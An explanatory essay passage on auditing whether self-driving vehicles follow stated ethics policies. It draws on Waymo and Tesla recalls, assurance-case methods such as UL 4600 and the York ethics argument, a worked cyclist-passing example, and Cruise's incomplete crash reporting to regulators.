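Waymo's fix for school buses could also affect how its vehicles respond to ambulances. The fix corrected a system that moved out of a bus's way too readily, but a vehicle does need to move out of an ambulance's way. Nothing published shows that the fix made vehicles slower to do so. Still, a developer should check for this kind of side effect by replaying the logs against every requirement, including those it didn't mean to affect.

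### Tesla's rolling stops

In the rolling-stop case, Tesla's vehicles did what the company had designed them to do. In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of FSD Beta, an early version of its driver-assistance system, a function that let the car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping completely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for using the function. These included that the driver had enabled it, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection, visibility was good, and every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

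These conditions are precise enough to be a model requirement. If Tesla had replayed its logs against them, it might have found no breaches, because the requirement itself conflicted with traffic law. A developer therefore has to compare the vehicle's conduct with its requirements, and also compare those requirements with the law and the published policy.

The function stayed in use for about 15 months. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss it, and the day after the second meeting decided to recall 53,822 vehicles. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla stated in its public notice, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, that later releases would not contain the function either. The breach was easy to explain and switch off because a person had written it into the software as a separate function.

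A year after Tesla switched the feature off, NHTSA raised four concerns about FSD Beta, including how long the car stayed still at some stop signs when nobody else was around. Tesla agreed to recall 362,758 vehicles but did not concur with the agency's analysis, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023). In *Over-the-Air (OTA) recall*, Tesla wrote that the remedy changed how the car slowed before a stop sign, to make the manoeuvre "more perceptible and natural".

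Similar behaviour then appeared for a different reason. Tesla moved to a network that learns from human driving, and InsideEVs describes a demonstration in which a car using it slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the line. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of human drivers in the company's data stop completely. According to Elon Musk, regulators insisted that the system obey stop signs, so Tesla trained it specially to do so. Because the network had learned the rolling stop from human drivers, Tesla could not remove it by disabling a function and instead had to train the network on examples that most drivers don't provide.

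Tesla presents this way of learning as a strength. Its page on European approval, *Article 39*, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and is incompatible with traditional rules-based regulation. But careful human drivers also roll through empty intersections, so choosing good drivers for the training data would not alone have produced full stops. If a principle requires more than good drivers usually do, the developer can't rely on imitation and has to measure how the vehicle drives.

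### Crash statistics as evidence

Waymo's crash record appears to be good. In its December 2025 recall announcement, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body funded by insurers, found a crash rate 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. Its researchers cautioned that different reporting requirements make the comparison difficult.

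Some companies' averages are less trustworthy than others. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) argued in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla had promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. But even accurate and complete crash statistics would not answer most questions about an ethics policy.

Counting crashes is the wrong way to find breaches of a written policy, because most breaches don't cause a crash. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault, and Tesla knew of none from rolling stops. When Waymo recalled its software over construction zones, federal data contained four incidents on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone. Yet six vehicles had driven into closed zones there in April. An article in Streetsblog USA makes the same point about vehicles that block bike lanes or emergency services.

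Another reason is that an average combines different kinds of crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 4 of which involve hitting a cyclist while overtaking. An automated fleet has 24 crashes over the same distance, a fall of 76%. If 8 of those 24 involve hitting a cyclist while overtaking, the fleet does this twice as often as human drivers. If none do, the fleet may be following its policy on cyclists very well. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the vehicles follow the policy.

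A higher crash rate wouldn't prove that the vehicles were ignoring the policy. Vehicles that always wait behind cyclists, as the policy requires, might be hit from behind more often by impatient drivers, which could raise the total number of crashes. The developer might then want to change the policy, even though the vehicles had followed it.

Crash statistics are most useful for principles about total harm. If a developer claims that its vehicles reduce deaths and injuries, the rate of deaths and injuries is the best evidence, and a low breach rate for clearance could not replace it. For a principle about a particular group or situation, the developer needs the breach rate for that principle, along with crash figures for that group where there are enough of them. Waymo treated these questions separately in December 2025, when it cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries but still recalled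 the software.

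## Putting the argument together and having it assessed

By this stage the developer has a written policy, requirements, planner settings, test results, decision records and breach rates. An assessor given all of this at once would struggle to tell which documents mattered. An assurance case arranges them into an argument so that someone else can find its weak points.

### The parts of an assurance case

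An assurance case starts with a claim about a system. The developer divides the claim into smaller and smaller sub-claims until each can be supported with a piece of evidence, such as a test report. The developer also states its assumptions, for example that cyclists in the town rarely swerve by more than 50 centimetres. If the main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, the result is a safety case. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform.

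The argument matters as much as the evidence. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, distinguishes building a coherent argument from gathering the documents that safety work produces. A developer with 400 test reports still has to explain why passing those tests means that cyclists are safe.

A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as roadside footage of a vehicle passing a cyclist at 1.1 metres. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the evidence. For example, if the program that measured the gaps used the planner's own estimate of the cyclist's position, its measurements don't show that the gaps were wide enough, although they may have been.

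Developers naturally look for evidence that supports their case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) therefore asks them to search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and to record their responses in it. They can answer a doubt, reduce it, or accept it as a residual risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the method leaves practitioners to decide how much doubt is acceptable, so an assessor should find out who accepted each remaining doubt and why.

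### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is a standard for products that operate without human supervision, including self-driving cars. It lists topics that a developer must cover in a safety case. For perception, the developer must report at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that the standard also attaches performance indicators to parts of the case. A developer could attach its breach rate to the claim about cyclists and reopen the claim if the rate rose.

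UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, no pass mark for safety and no requirements for the ethical aspects of a product's behaviour. An assessor can therefore find that a safety case conforms to the standard without judging how much room the vehicle should give cyclists.

To establish conformance with UL 4600, the developer audits itself and gets an independent assessment. But the assessor may be the developer's own employee, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A reader who sees "independently assessed under UL 4600" should ask who pays the assessor and who could overrule them.

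### The York ethics argument

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to ethics in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The top claim in their template, developed at the University of York, is that nobody affected by the system could reasonably reject the decision to use it, which is more demanding than the top claim of a safety case.

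The developer lists everyone affected, including pedestrians and taxi drivers who might lose their jobs. In three tables, it records the benefits for each group, the remaining risks and any limits on people's control over their own lives. These tables correspond to the principles of doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respecting autonomy. A fourth principle, justice, governs how the developer combines them. The developer has to make sure that no group bears only risk and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. A mixed team, including the affected groups or their representatives, then adjusts the arrangement until everyone can accept it without an unpalatable compromise. A supporting principle, transparency, covers the information people need to check all this.

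Suppose a robotaxi service reduces total deaths but slightly increases the risk to cyclists and gives them no benefit. A safety case based on total deaths could succeed, but the York argument would fail until the developer reduced the cyclists' risk or gave them some benefit. The York argument also covers harms that safety engineers have usually ignored, such as anxiety and loss of privacy.

Porter and colleagues illustrated the template with an imaginary robotaxi service and left real examples to later work. They acknowledged that nobody had settled how to measure several things it covers, including psychological harm, and warned against using the template as a checklist. The final step seems optimistic, since a developer with money at stake and a cyclists' association may never agree.

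The template also addresses a different question from whether a vehicle follows its ethics policy, since a developer could follow a bad policy perfectly. Menon and Alexander's *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* proposes an ethics assurance case to show that design and safety decisions reflect a stated ethical position, which is closer to what is needed here.

### A short case for one claim

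The claim that "the vehicle does not trade a cyclist's safety for its passengers' time beyond the stated limit" has no definite meaning until the developer states the limit. Suppose the developer's policy sets two limits for driving in towns. The vehicle must leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist, and it must not add more than 0.25 deaths per million such manoeuvres to the cyclist's risk for each second it saves.

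With the invented figures from the planner example, the wide pass raises her risk from 0.2 to 2 and saves 8 seconds. The added risk is 1.8 ÷ 8, or about 0.23 per second saved, which is just within the limit. The narrow pass adds 9.8 to her risk, or about 1.2 per second saved, and breaks both limits.

The case needs at least six links:

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The limits express the policy | A signed decision with reasons and rejected alternatives | Someone chose limits that the vehicle already met |
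| The planner applies the limits | Code review, removal tests, decision records | Other costs outweigh them |
| Perception locates cyclists accurately | Position errors and missed cyclists, by day and night | The test streets were easier than the real ones |
| **The risk estimates are about right (weakest link)** | Crash data, injury research, records of near misses | Deaths are too rare to check the estimates |
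| The vehicles keep within the limits on the road | Breach rates, checked with outside measurements | The vehicles measured their own compliance |
| Updates preserve all of this | Repeated tests for every release | An urgent fix skipped the tests |

The case assumes that the vehicle is inside its operational design domain and that cyclists there behave much like those in the developer's data.

Simple arithmetic can expose a fault in the second link. The planner in the earlier example counted each second of delay as 0.5, twice the stated limit. Suppose the vehicle can either pass at once with a gap of just over 1.5 metres, at a risk of 3 to the cyclist and none to anyone else, or wait 8 seconds. Passing scores 3 and waiting scores 4.3, so the vehicle passes. This adds 2.8 to the cyclist's risk to save 8 seconds, or 0.35 per second, which is above the limit of 0.25. The planner has therefore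 broken the policy while working as designed. Reducing the delay weight to 0.25 would make the vehicle wait in this scene, but a separate check on the cyclist's own risk would be more reliable, because the planner's total includes everyone's risk.

The risk estimates are the weakest part of the argument because almost no evidence from the road can confirm them. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 1.5 million passes without a death to show that the risk is below 2 in a million. A fleet that passes 50,000 cyclists a day would need a month. But the risks in this example are invented and probably far too high. If the real ones were a thousand times smaller, the same check would take about 82 years. If the model underestimated the added risk of the wide pass by half, every record would show 0.23 per second when the true figure was 0.45.

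Near misses and injuries are more common than deaths, so the developer can use them to test the model, as long as it explains why they should predict deaths. The developer should also rely mainly on the 1.5-metre limit, which anyone with a distance sensor can check, and present the per-second limit as an estimate.

An argument can be weak even if each of its six links is well supported. If each link has a 95% chance of being true and the links are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If they aren't independent, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. These percentages are meant only to illustrate the risk in long arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

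### How an assessor would attack it

An assessor could start by asking what result would have made the developer withdraw the claim. If nobody can name one, the tests were probably not much of a test. Other useful questions are:

- Which limits did the developer consider and reject, and who objected?
- In which recorded scene did the planner come closest to the limit?
- Who can change the delay weight, and when did someone last do so?
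- Which doubts remain open, and who accepted them?

The assessor should choose the samples. A good approach is to pick 60 encounters from roadside footage, complaints and the vehicles' location records, then ask for the full decision record of each. If 5% of the fleet's records are missing or incomplete, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Choosing only from the developer's list of detected cyclists would leave out everyone the vehicles failed to detect.

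The assessor should also ask for scenes where two options had nearly equal scores and rerun them, along with extra scenes at night, on narrow streets and with children. They should ask for the failed tests from the last few releases too. If the developer has none, it may have deleted them, since passing every test would take a lot of luck.

Several signs suggest that a case was written as a formality. The developer may have set the limit after the tests, at a value the vehicle had already met. The evidence may consist mostly of training certificates and process manuals, with few measurements of the vehicle. The case may cite no software version, or an outdated one. Perhaps the most telling sign is that nobody can name a change the developer made to the vehicle because of the case.

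### Who should do the assessing

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Best, including informal knowledge | Weakest | Strong on the system, often weak on ethics |
| A hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, since the developer pays | Strong on processes, varies on planners and ethics |
| A public authority | Potentially full, if the law gives it powers | Strongest | Often short of specialists |

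Developers normally start by assessing their own systems. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses its own methods to decide when its system is ready for a new environment. Waymo's engineers know the system better than any outside assessor could, but they also want to launch it, which may bias their judgment.

Hired assessors can examine a company closely without examining much of what its vehicles decide. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme met an industry guideline and an international standard on assurance cases. This is reasonable evidence that Waymo manages its safety case carefully. But such an audit doesn't establish that the safety case's conclusion is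 true, and the announcement doesn't mention any ethical principle.

TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, including a site visit of several days, and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. Two months after the announcement, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. One mistake doesn't show that the auditors were wrong, but it does show that a good process audit guarantees little about a particular decision. An earlier review went further by including closed-course tests of whether the vehicle could recognise officers' instructions and handle accident scenes, in which TÜV SÜD took part, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024).

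Public authorities don't always use their powers fully. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower tells those who assess safety cases for hazardous industrial sites to take information at face value unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. That is understandable when a small team covers many sites, but a vehicle assessor who worked this way would probably miss something the developer had left out.

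The best arrangement would probably be a combination in which the authority appoints the assessor and sets the scope, while the developer pays a fixed fee and opens its records. This would prevent the developer from picking a lenient firm or excluding the planner from the assessment.

### What developers have published

Several developers have published how they argue that their vehicles are safe. Uber's self-driving unit released its safety case framework in 2019 for anyone to use, and Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the structure and topics of its own framework.

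Waymo has published more than most companies. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out its approach. The safety case's top claim is that the service has no unreasonable risk, and the argument covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its behaviour and the running of the service. Waymo classifies its criteria for behaviour partly by how severe a collision could be and partly by the vehicle's role in the conflict. Classifying by role could easily involve an ethical choice, much like nuTonomy's decision to rank collisions by fault. In a later post on its twelve criteria for deployment, Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to build a safety case.

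A search of developers' safety publications, standards pages and research papers found no developer that had traced a published ethical principle through a requirement and the planner to decisions on the road. The search covered only a few developers in detail and could not include confidential safety cases, so a developer may have done this privately or published it under a different name. But a developer with a complete example would have good reason to advertise it.

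### How Cruise withheld a good record

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward about 6 metres with her underneath. According to Cruise, the car had misinterpreted the collision as a side impact.

Cruise's technical record of the incident was good. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reconstructed the events of the following day in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. A 45-second video from nine cameras was available by 2:14 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, using data from the remote assistance centre, told colleagues in a group chat that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise met regulators that day.

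In those meetings, Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. They planned to let the video "speak for itself" and expected the regulators to ask questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video fully and clearly. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the video who said the dragging was easy to miss, so officials could have overlooked it even with a good connection. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision.

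Cruise's written account was worse. NHTSA required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* records that Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day report and did not correct the omission in its ten-day report, although it had sent NHTSA the full video on the first day. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, and Cruise agreed to pay a further $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge.

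The case also shows the limits of a hired investigator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. It severely criticised its clients, Cruise and General Motors, but concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. The firm had not interviewed the regulators, and prosecutors may have weighed the same facts differently.

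No improvement to the car's recorder would have prevented this failure. An ethics case therefore needs a sub-claim about disclosure, with its own evidence. The assessor could choose ten past incidents, compare the internal messages and logs with what the developer told the authority, and count the important omissions. Regulators could also require a written summary of everything the vehicle did until its final stop, so that a video would no longer count as an explanation.

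### Whether to disclose weights and thresholds

Developers may object that people will exploit disclosed settings. A pedestrian who knows that the vehicle always yields can step out in front of it, and a driver who knows its following distance can cut in. But people can learn both by watching the vehicles for an afternoon, and the 1.5-metre gap is already in German law. The objection is stronger for technical thresholds, such as the minimum confidence at which the perception system reports a person, because someone could use these to hide an obstacle or provoke hard braking. Porter and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with security.

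The worry about litigation is more serious. A lawyer for an injured cyclist could tell a jury that the developer had accepted a specific increase in her risk to save a passenger 8 seconds. Every driver who overtakes makes a similar trade, but few record it. A competitor that had not stated a limit would have no such record to produce in court.

Secrecy may not help much, though, because courts in the EU can order disclosure under the revised product liability rules. A developer with a documented limit can at least show that it considered the cyclist, gave reasons and tested the result, while a competitor without one would have to explain why it never set a limit. This argument is weaker where courts have less power to obtain documents. A regulator there could remove the disadvantage of documenting a limit by requiring every developer to state one.

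Developers should publish the limits and the breach rates, and show the weights to an assessor in confidence. It helps a cyclist to know that vehicles must leave her 1.5 metres and fail to do so in 0.4% of passes, but a delay weight of 0.5 is of little use to her unless she also knows every other term and weight in the planner.

### Whether an ethics case adds anything to a safety case

Sceptics can fairly say that a safety case already protects cyclists. Porter and colleagues themselves call safety a subset of ethics, and a second document means more work for engineers who could be fixing the vehicle's perception. In AI Futures' *Ethical Crashing and Safety Requirements of Autonomous Vehicles*, a philosopher makes the related argument that the ethical debate should move from unavoidable crashes to the safety requirements people should demand.

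This works only if the safety case covers who bears the risk, and many safety cases aren't required to. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses a common test called positive risk balance. The developer multiplies the system's rate of injuries at each level of severity by a safety factor, and the result must be lower than the rate for human drivers. As with any test based on totals, a system can pass while injuring more cyclists than human drivers do. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists such transfers of risk among the reasons that being safer than a human driver overall is not enough.

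The developer could fix this by making the comparison separately for cyclists, as Bonnefon and colleagues recommended. The ethics case would still be needed, though the sceptic might consider it redundant. Suppose the vehicles injure 8 cyclists where human drivers would injure 10, but would injure only 4 if they waited an average of 3 seconds longer behind each cyclist. The safety case then succeeds for cyclists too, but it doesn't show whether the developer has traded cyclists' safety for its passengers' time beyond its stated limit. No one would have to answer that question unless the ethics case included a claim about the trade.

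The developer can add that claim to the safety case as another branch, rather than write a separate document, and support it with the same evidence about perception and updates. Engineers are then more likely to keep it current, and an assessor who finds that the vehicles misjudge cyclists' positions will see at once that both claims are in doubt.
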